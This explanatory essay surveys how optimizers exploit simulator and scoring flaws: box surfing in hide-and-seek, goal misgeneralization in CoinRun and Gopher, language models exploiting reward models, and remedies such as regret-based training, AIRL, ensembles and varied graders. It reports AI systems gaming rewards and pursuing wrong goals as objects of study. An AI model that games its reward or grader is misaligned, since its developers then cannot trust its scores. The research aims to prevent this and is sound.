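Suppose a shortcut fails on 1 percent of real chips. Testing ten real chips has about a 10 percent chance of exposing it. Testing a thousand simulated chips will almost certainly expose it if the failure comes from a parameter that the simulator varies realistically, but no number of simulated chips will expose a failure caused by an effect the simulator omits.

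Some circuits should therefore pass one test and fail the other.

| What the circuit does | Ten real chips in one laboratory | Thousands of simulated chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifies a signal from nearby computers | passes | fails |
| Uses coupling between cells that occurs on every chip | passes | fails |
| Stops working under a rare combination of gate delays | probably passes | fails |
| Needs currents that only the simulator permits | fails | passes |

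These are predictions, but some have precedents. Thompson's 1996 circuit failed in a digital simulation, and Koza and colleagues used SPICE to evolve circuits whose currents made them impossible to build.

A circuit that uses coupling between cells will work in every product if every chip of that model has the coupling, and Thompson wanted evolution to find such designs. Requiring a circuit to work both in simulation and on physical chips closes more loopholes, but it also rejects designs that make good use of physics missing from the simulator.

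Likewise, a gait that uses the springiness of real legs could work on every robot of the same model but fail in a simulator with rigid legs. However, physical tests on ten new robots would miss the effects of wear, because all their joints are unworn. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that wear changes properties such as stiffness and backlash. A programmer who thinks of wear can simulate old joints in an afternoon.

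### Hide-and-seek in random arenas

A structural error is a mistake in how a simulator works, such as a wrong rule for contact, rather than a wrong number in a correct rule. Randomizing the numbers does not correct the rule. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known example.

Researchers at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in the physics engine MuJoCo. Hiders earned a reward of 1 when all were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. Agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place. The program generated a new arena for each game, with one to three players per team, three to nine boxes, and random walls and starting positions.

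After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb into the shelters, and the hiders soon responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them. After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to push a box up to a locked ramp, climb onto it, and ride it to the shelter. The team had not foreseen this "box surfing," according to Quanta Magazine.

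Box surfing worked because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator allowed this even when they were not standing on the ground. An agent that stood on a box and held on to it could therefore move the box with it. This rule was the same in every arena, so seekers were never penalized for relying on it.

Randomization may even have helped the agents find the box surfing exploit. With random walls, they went through all six strategies the researchers identified, and box surfing was the fifth. Without walls, they reached at most four, and only two in the least varied arena. Box surfing required skill with ramps and boxes, and the more varied arenas seem to have produced more capable agents.

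The hiders eventually learned to block box surfing by locking all the boxes before building their shelter, though the physics engine still permitted it. An opponent that loses from an exploit is rewarded for blocking it, which is also the idea behind adversarial training. But the hiders could defend themselves this way only because the game let them lock boxes, and teams of one or two often ran out of time.

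Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists other exploits from the same project. Hiders used the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it forever. The researchers stopped this by adding a −10 penalty to the reward of agents that went too far outside the play area. Baker and colleagues left finding a general way to prevent such behavior to future research. OpenAI's post about the project describes unintended exploits as quite common.

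Box surfing did no harm because the agents never had to leave the simulator, and the researchers counted it as a strategy. But the experiment shows that training on hundreds of millions of varied games does not remove an exploit that works in all of them.

### A false contact

Structural errors can also make a good policy look bad. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined more than ten robot-control models on five simulated benchmarks. In many failed episodes, the policy put the object where it belonged, but the simulator then threw it back out of place. The benchmarks' scripted demonstrations failed in the same way.

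The cause was a fixed threshold in PhysX, a widely used physics engine. It made the engine detect an overlap of about two centimeters between an object and the thin wall of its container when the two were not touching, and the engine then pushed them apart. Varying the object's mass or the friction would presumably not have removed the problem, because the threshold is part of the collision detection.

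Zhou and colleagues found the error with a program that records every step of the simulation. It flags any object that, on contact, starts moving faster than gravity or the robot's touch could make it move. After they repaired the engine, the ranking of five models in simulation followed their ranking on a real robot.

None of these policies benefited from the false contact. The same check should catch some policies that do benefit from one, since an object that flies off without a sufficient push is just as suspicious when it lands on the target as when it lands on the floor. The check needs only a physical law that the simulator should obey, not a list of possible exploits.

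### Simulators that are themselves learned

Researchers can replace a hand-written simulator with a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next, then train a policy on the network's predictions. The network has no friction or mass setting to randomize, so Wellmer and Kwok (2021), in *Dropout's Dream Land*, varied the network itself using dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. Each choice of units gives slightly different predictions and so acts as a different simulator.

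Dropout was applied twice, with a probability of 5 percent while the network learned from the recordings and 10 percent while the controller practiced. The controller then had to drive in the actual racing game, which it had never used in training.

| Simulator in which the controller practiced | Average score in the actual game |
|---|---|
| One learned network | 388 |
| One network, weak noise added to its predictions | 442 |
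| One network, strong noise added to its predictions | 180 |
| Two networks, one per episode | 402 |
| Dropout only while the network learned | −36 |
| Dropout in both stages | 610 |

Random driving scored −53, and an expert policy scored 885. The network trained with dropout predicted the game less accurately than the ordinary one, so the improvement did not come from better predictions. Wellmer and Kwok suspect that controllers in the single network had exploited its errors, and that exploiting many networks at once is harder. They did not examine individual exploits, and each score comes from one selected controller.

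Dropout helped less in a game where the player dodges fireballs, raising the average survival time from 849 to 933 steps. An earlier method, which makes the network's predictions more random, had reportedly scored higher, but Wellmer and Kwok could not reproduce that result.

Dropout varies a simulator without anyone having to specify which parameters to vary, as testing on several real chips does. But all the variants learned from the same recordings, so none has any basis for predicting an event that the recordings don't contain.

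*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) describes such a case. Singh rebuilt a published network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and trained it on the 10,000 recorded steps that the network's creators had released. The robot never falls in these recordings. Policies trained in three rebuilt simulators scored 3.79 to 5.13 in those simulators, while a policy trained in the original released network scored 2.07. In a separate MuJoCo model of the robot, the three policies fell in every episode, and the policy from the original network fell in 10 percent of episodes.

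The rebuilt simulators had predicted a fall in at most 0.2 percent of episodes. The policies had moved into states far outside the recordings, where the networks wrongly predicted that the robot would stay upright. Singh calls this model exploitation.

The network's creators had proposed a safeguard that runs five versions of the predictor side by side and reduces the policy's reward when they disagree. This penalty should keep the policy close to familiar states, but with it, one of Singh's policies stood still and another fell in every episode.

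Singh then trained new simulators on six million steps from the MuJoCo model, with varied physics in half of the episodes. Policies still did not learn to walk in them. In one case, a penalty for disagreement, meant to close a simulator loophole, opened a score loophole. The penalty outweighed any reward the policy could get by walking, so the policy learned to end the simulated episode at once, and episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1. Singh attributes part of the failure to poorly chosen scales for the training error and too little training.

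More accurate predictions did not reliably help either. Singh fine-tuned the released network on the new physics to produce 18 copies, and all of them predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. Policies from 13 of the 18 still failed. A better guide was to take a policy known to walk and test whether it still walked in each simulator, but a team building its first simulator may not have such a policy. Singh worked alone and did not use a real robot, so these results need confirmation.

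### Training across several physics engines

Structural errors differ between physics engines, so a designer can vary them by using several engines. Muratore and colleagues mention notable differences when researchers moved a policy from the Vortex engine to Bullet and back, and name friction and contact models among the typical causes.

*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained policies for a humanoid robot to imitate 14 recorded human motions, using three simulators at the same time: IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis. It then tested the policies in MuJoCo, a simulator not used in training. An attempt failed if the body's average position error ever exceeded half a meter.

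| Training simulators | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|
| IsaacSim | 4% |
| Genesis | 12% |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 10% |
| IsaacGym | 50% |
| All three | 56% |

The combination did best. Lei and colleagues emphasize its gain of 52.8 percentage points over IsaacSim alone, but its gain over IsaacGym alone was 6.4 points. Combining IsaacSim and Genesis worked no better in MuJoCo than Genesis alone, but in IsaacGym it succeeded 40 percent of the time, compared with 14 and 4 percent for the two simulators separately.

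Lei and colleagues compared training in several engines with ordinary parameter randomization on only one motion. Policies trained in a single engine with randomized parameters succeeded in MuJoCo 10 percent of the time, as did a policy trained in two engines without randomized parameters. The policy trained in all three engines always succeeded. They also report success on a real robot but give no counts, and those policies had parameter randomization as well. None of these tests shows whether the failures came from exploits or from ordinary mismatches between engines.

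The paper also proves that a mixture of engines has a smaller reality gap than any single engine, assuming that real physics is closer to some mixture than to any one engine. If engines A and B each give one definite prediction, the distance measure in the proof equals the weighted average of their errors. Errors in opposite directions then do not cancel, so no mixture of the two is closer to real physics than the better engine.

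Using several physics engines helps if they fail in different situations, but not if they all share a simplification, such as rigid legs. Suppose engine A misplaces a foot by 4 cm when the robot lands but places it correctly when the robot pushes off, and engine B does the reverse. Each engine's largest error is 4 cm, but an equal mixture of the two is never off by more than 2 cm. If both engines misplace the foot by 4 cm on landing, so does every mixture of them. IsaacGym and IsaacSim both run on PhysX, so an error like the false contact could affect two of the three simulators.

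A designer can also keep one physics engine out of training and use it as a test. *H2-COMPACT* (2025), on a humanoid robot that carries objects with a person, trained its policy in Isaac Gym with randomized ground contact, robot mass and pushes. It then checked the policy in MuJoCo before putting it on the real robot. Such a check can expose a policy that depends on the training engine's errors, as long as the designer does not keep revising the policy until it passes.

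### Regularities in the randomization

An optimizer can exploit the randomization itself. The experimental evidence for this involves noise, which both the jittering light seeker and Miller and Hartmann's six-gate multipliers exploited. Jakobi's method reduces the problem, but only if the designer notices what has stayed constant.

A fixed set of test chips is also a regularity, and only new chips can reveal that a circuit depends on it.

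Domain randomization usually leaves a regularity to exploit because each simulator keeps its parameters for a whole episode. Muratore and colleagues describe this as the most common practice, although it has no rigorous theoretical justification. A policy with memory can identify the simulator during the episode and could then exploit its errors, although nobody showed that OpenAI's policies exploited a simulator error this way. When training spans several engines, a policy could likewise identify which engine it is in and exploit that engine's errors.

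Redrawing at every step makes this harder. Wellmer and Kwok tried both schedules. In the fireball game, controllers survived for 933 steps when the active units changed at every step and 786 when they changed only between episodes. They attribute the difference to the much larger number of simulators the controller encountered. In the racing game, the two schedules gave similar results. But redrawing at every step is often impractical for physical parameters. If the sizes of stacked cubes changed while their positions stayed fixed, the cubes would overlap or lose contact.

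### Flaws in the score

Varying the conditions helps least when the score is flawed, because the flaw usually applies under all of them. Variation can even make the problem worse. When the cabinet's position varied widely, Chebotar and colleagues' robot arm went no further than reaching the drawer's handle. But strong motor noise helped Carvalho and Nolfi's simulated robots, which got stuck standing still less often.

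Singh first scored policies by the reward from the original training program. Policies from two badly damaged simulators never fell, because they stood still and ignored every command. By this score, the two simulators ranked third and fourth of nine, ahead of one whose policies could walk. Singh then scored policies on how well they followed the commanded speed and direction. On this measure, a policy that stood still scored 0.069, and the creators' own policy scored 0.942.

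To solve these problems, Singh replaced the score, Thompson recalibrated it, and Baker and colleagues added a penalty. An engineer can sometimes vary the measurement instead. If each of Thompson's ten chips had a different type of integrator with its own small error, a circuit that copied its input would gain credit from some integrators and lose it with others. This works for errors that differ between instruments. It would not have helped with Whitley and colleagues' oscillator, because any accurate counter would have given full credit for the right number of irregular pulses.

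## Applying the same methods to learned goals and reward models

In most of the experiments so far, an engineer wrote the score and the optimizer searched for a design that scored well. Training can also produce an objective, and "learned objective" has two meanings. It can mean the goal that a trained policy in effect pursues, which may differ from the goal its reward expresses, or a reward function fitted to data, such as demonstrations or human judgments, and then used to train a policy. Varying the training environments can correct a wrong goal in the policy if the reward is right, but it helps much less when the reward itself is wrong.

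### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game, to measure how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles that kill it on contact to reach a coin, its only source of reward. A program can generate any number of different levels, so training in CoinRun is a form of domain randomization, but the coin is always at the far right.

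Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the end, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them as if it had a different goal. The reward was correct throughout, because agents received it only for reaching the coin.

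An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so the test needs a baseline. Langosco and colleagues estimated one by making the coin invisible to the agent. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment with 100,000 training levels, in which the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

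Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels greatly improved the agents' behavior when the coin was moved, and larger shares helped further. In Jakobi's terms, the coin's position was an implementation aspect, and even occasional variation made agents less likely to rely on it.

In a maze game, the agent was a mouse that had to find cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Training with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner helped, but agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Small variations in every level may therefore achieve less than large variations in a few, although the two games are too different to compare directly.

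Training sometimes leaves open which goal is right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The training reward fits both "yellow things" and "lines," and the designer might have meant either.

The researchers also examined the critic, the second network that estimates future reward during training. In CoinRun, its estimates were high near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned to move right even though the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, so an engineer who inspected only the critic would have mispredicted what the policy would do.

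### Goals that fit the training conditions

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) collected further cases in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They count a policy as having a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not anything inside the network represents that goal.

In one of their games, an agent earns reward for collecting apples and loses it when monsters catch it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters but earn no reward. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so collecting shields makes sense then. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes long after they had destroyed the monsters, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the later, monster-free period and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps. Episode length was the condition that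 needed to vary, as test length was for circuits that run normally for a while and then change their behavior.

Another agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know. During training, an expert visited them in the correct order, so following the expert worked. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed the partner and received repeated penalties. The agent could observe these penalties but had apparently never needed to learn how to respond to them.

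Language models can misgeneralize from examples in a prompt, without further training. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as j + o − 6. Each expression had two unknown variables, and the model had to ask the user for their values. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. When there were none, it asked redundant questions, such as what the value of 6 was. Every sample dialogue contained a question, so the rule "ask at least once, then answer" fitted the examples as well as the intended rule did.

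These failures resemble physical loopholes more than score loopholes, so tests in varied conditions can reveal them.

### How rare the revealing cases can be

The CoinRun agents needed only a few revealing levels, but other tasks need more. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a high average score can hide a wrongly learned goal. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner scores 0 in those mazes and 1 in the rest, for an average of 0.99. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may stop at this policy.

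They propose ranking policies by regret, the gap between a policy's score in a level and the best score that any policy could get there:

regret(policy, c) = max over policies′ of J(policy′, c) − J(policy, c)

Training then aims to minimize the policy's largest regret in any level. The mouse that goes to the corner has a regret of 1 in every solvable maze where that leaves it without the cheese, however rare such mazes are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the smallest achievable maximum regret has an average score within ε of the best possible for any mixture of the levels. The proof assumes the policy can observe which level it is in, but a slightly weaker bound holds if it cannot.

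Regret also avoids the problem that impossible conditions cause in worst-case training. In a maze with no route to the cheese, the best possible score is 0, so every policy's regret is 0 and the ranking of policies depends on the solvable mazes.

One study compared domain randomization with two regret-based methods in three small grid games, varying the share of revealing levels from 0.001 to 10 percent. With domain randomization, agents pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10 percent in two games and 1 percent in the third.

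Both regret-based methods keep a store of levels with high estimated regret and train agents on them. One also creates similar levels by making small random edits to stored ones. In the cheese-and-corner game, both methods produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1 percent of levels were revealing, and some versions did so with fewer.

The best possible score in a level is usually unknown, so the program has to estimate it. The simpler estimator used the highest score the agent had achieved there. This worked badly in a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests. In levels with few chests, the agent rarely scored well by chance, so the program underestimated the best score and therefore the regret. The method that edits levels then did worse than domain randomization. When a graph algorithm supplied the exact best score, the same method worked in all three games at every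 share above zero.

The problem is harder when the share of revealing levels is zero. A method that only replays levels cannot replay one it has never drawn. The editing method could still succeed, but only if its edits produced revealing levels. The researchers also assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels, and they acknowledge that a real reward function may be wrong in exactly these cases.

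### Rewards that survive a change of dynamics

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. It suits tasks that an engineer can demonstrate but not easily score. The program records an expert and looks for a reward under which the expert's behavior would be optimal. Many rewards usually fit. For example, one can replace the true reward r with

r̂ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

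where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Over a long episode the added terms cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) show in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such a reward may fail once the dynamics change. Suppose a robot is at a fork where the left path leads to a goal worth 1 and the right path leads to a dead end. Let γ be 0.9 and Φ be the value of each state. The altered reward is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 for turning left and 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 for turning right. If someone moves the walls so that the right path leads to the goal, a program that has stored these numbers as the rewards for "left" and "right" will still send the robot left.

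Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), learns the reward and the added terms as separate functions:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward that the engineer wants to keep, and h absorbs the rest. Training repeats three steps.

1. The current policy produces recordings of its behavior.
2. A discriminator learns to distinguish these recordings from the expert's. It estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as exp(f) / (exp(f) + π), where π is the probability that the policy would choose the same action.
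3. The policy trains on the reward f − log π, which is higher for steps that look more like the expert's.

Afterward the engineer discards h and uses g to train a new policy in the new environment. The function g can depend only on the state, so it cannot directly reward an action such as "turn left". Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic and sufficiently connected.

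In one test, researchers learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forward. They then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the learned reward made the robot turn to face forward and crawl on its two working legs. It scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. A policy that had learned to copy the original robot's behavior directly, without inferring a reward, scored −59 on the altered robot.

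Restricting g lowered AIRL's score on an unaltered running robot from 1,840, with a reward that could depend on both state and action, to 892, with one that depended only on the state. The method protects the reward by limiting its inputs, as OpenAI did when it withheld the fingertip sensors from its robot hand's policy. It does not use varied training environments, and other ambiguities remain. If every demonstration came from CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the wall would both explain the demonstrations.

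### A stated reward as evidence

Engineers who write a reward by hand usually have particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wants in those situations, rather than as a definition that holds everywhere.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Its designer considers only dirt, grass and targets, and tests the reward on a map with these three. The robot later encounters lava. The written reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that maximizes it as written may drive straight through the lava.

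Let w be a list of weights, one for each type of terrain, and w̃ the list that the designer wrote. The program computes how plausible it is that w contains the weights the designer really wants:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The list φ̃ records how much of each terrain the robot crosses, on average, when it follows w̃ on the training map, so w·φ̃ is the reward this behavior would earn if w were the true weights. A larger β means more trust in the designer's competence, and Z(w) corrects for weights that would give every behavior a high reward. The training map has no lava, so lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 explain the written reward equally well.

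The robot then draws a sample of plausible weights and plans for the worst of them:

max over paths of Σ min over sampled w of w·φ(s)

The sum runs over the states s along the path, and φ(s) describes the terrain there. This applies the worst-case reasoning of robust reinforcement learning to possible rewards rather than possible dynamics. Some plausible weights penalize lava heavily, so the robot drives around it. Choosing the worst weights separately at each step, much as the adversary does with a rectangular uncertainty set, worked considerably better than choosing one list of weights for the whole path.

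A second experiment used two sensors that always gave the same terrain reading on the training map. On the test map, the first sensor read lava as a target and the second read it as grass. A robot that followed the written reward literally could end up in the lava, because that reward happened to rely on the first sensor. The program found that weights on either sensor would have explained the training behavior, so the robot preferred the real target, where both sensors agreed.

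Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also replaced the robot's terrain labels with 50 raw measurements per square. The robot still mostly avoided lava when the designer's reward was a simple function of these measurements. Every method did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as a target.

The cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would have liked. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes a good approximation of the true one, and it assumes that designers do not make systematic errors. All the experiments used small grid maps and simulated designers.

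*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several training environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each one, and the program infers a single true reward that would explain them. It assumes that the errors in the separate rewards are independent, much as an engineer might hope that ten chips have unrelated quirks. This assumption fails when the designer makes the same omission in every reward, for example by never thinking of lava.

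### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often train a language model using scores from a reward model, a network that learns from human judgments to predict which answers people prefer. The language model can then learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. One remedy is to score each answer with an ensemble of reward models and use the average or lowest score.

Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduce this exploitation but do not end it, because their members share some errors. Ensembles helped more when their members differed in pretraining, the first stage of training on general text.

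Thompson wanted chips from separate batches for a similar reason. An invented example shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose that 10 percent of tricks fool every reward model, whatever its pretraining, and that each of the other tricks has a 30 percent chance of fooling any given model, independently of the other models.

| Number of reward models | Share of tricks that fool all of them |
|---|---|
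| 1 | 37% |
| 5 | 10.2% |
| 10 | 10.0% |

Going from one model to five removes most of the tricks, but adding five more removes almost none. To get below 10 percent, the developer needs models that differ in more ways.

The analogy with chips is limited because tests judge every chip by the same correct standard, whether it distinguishes the tones, while reward models learn their standard from data. Reward models trained on the same judgments can all learn the same bias. If the people who judged the answers tended to prefer long ones, different pretraining would not remove that preference. A developer could instead apply Jakobi's reasoning to the data and add comparisons in which length varies independently of quality, so that length no longer predicts the better answer. As with Jakobi's implementation aspects, someone has to notice the length bias first.

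### Randomized training for agents that use tools

Language models increasingly act as agents that call software tools, such as a weather service or a database. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied domain randomization to such agents. It altered 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks, using 22 kinds of changes, most of which correspond to failures that users of agent software had reported. Including the unaltered tasks, this made 3,721 test cases.

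The alterations fall into four groups. The first changes the wording of requests or tool descriptions, for example by adding typos. The second adds a competing tool, often with the same name as the correct one. The third makes names and descriptions misleading, such as by putting "Budget" in the name of a more expensive tool. The researchers call these "reward" perturbations, but they change only what the agent reads about the tools, not the score. The fourth makes the first tool call fail with a timeout or an error message, so the agent has to try again.

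The study tested 21 models, most with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters and none among the strongest of 2026. Changes in wording lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, failed calls lowered it by roughly 30, and misleading names and descriptions lowered it by roughly 40. Larger models were more accurate on the unaltered tasks but not reliably more robust. In one family, misleading descriptions lowered accuracy by 43 points at 8 billion parameters and by 51 points at 32 billion.

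For the training experiment, the researchers took a published reinforcement learning recipe for a 3-billion-parameter model and changed only the data. They applied the 16 alterations from the first three groups to its roughly 4,000 training examples. Failed calls never occurred in training. Another version kept about half of the original examples.

| Measure | Original training | All examples altered | Half altered |
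|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered tasks | 63.8% | 64.3% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy on all altered tasks | 40.4% | 46.3% | 46.1% |
| Points lost to changed wording | 2.0 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| Points lost to competing tools | 14.3 | 14.7 | 15.2 |
| Points lost to misleading descriptions | 45.0 | 33.1 | 36.4 |
| Points lost to failed calls | 31.5 | 23.1 | 23.2 |

The altered training helped without lowering accuracy on ordinary tasks, but the model still lost a third of the available points to misleading descriptions. Training on competing tools did not improve how the model handled them. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model was too small for this.

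The improvement on failed calls is more surprising, since the model had never practiced them. Failed attempts fell from 808 to 702. The model gave up without another call in 380 of these cases under the original training and in about 240 after altered training. Cases in which it tried again but made a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462. The researchers conclude that the model had become more persistent. Similarly, Rajeswaran and colleagues' simulated hopper coped with changes in torso mass, which had not varied in training.

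In another comparison, training on changed wording and competing tools alone raised accuracy under misleading descriptions from 18.8 to 23.0 percent. A training set of the same size that also included misleading descriptions raised it to 30.3 percent. Spillover from the other alterations thus produced a little over a third of the improvement that came from including misleading descriptions.

All these tasks have a correct tool call that a program can check by fixed rules, in both training and testing. The experiment therefore varied the conditions around a largely reliable score, and it offers no evidence about agents whose score is wrong.

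### Varying the graders

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalizes the problem of a wrong score. The true reward r* assigns a value to every outcome but is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent maximizes a proxy r̂. The proxy ranks outcomes in the same order whatever environment produced them. If r̂ ranks a confident wrong answer above an honest "I don't know," adding typing errors, timeouts and misleading tools to the training environment will not reverse that order. This variation may even make the agent give confident wrong answers more reliably.

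A developer can vary the grader instead of the environment. Suppose each training episode uses one of five graders at random, and a trick gains 0.5 points with one of them but loses 0.2 with each of the other four. On average the trick changes the score by (0.5 − 4 × 0.2) / 5 = −0.06, so training discourages it. Training still rewards a trick that gains 0.5 with all five. The policy must also be unable to tell which grader is in use. If the graders' instructions differ in style and the policy can read them, it could use the trick only with the grader that rewards it, just as a policy with memory could identify a simulator and exploit its errors.

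The evidence that different graders help comes mainly from the reward-model ensembles and, on a much smaller scale, from the robot with two sensors. In both cases, the benefit depended on the measures failing in different places.

Developers can also use an independent measure solely as a check, like the one that revealed Singh's motionless policies. For a language model, they might run the code it wrote or have an expert verify a sample of its factual claims. Like chips held back from a search, such a check stays informative only if developers do not use it to choose among candidates.
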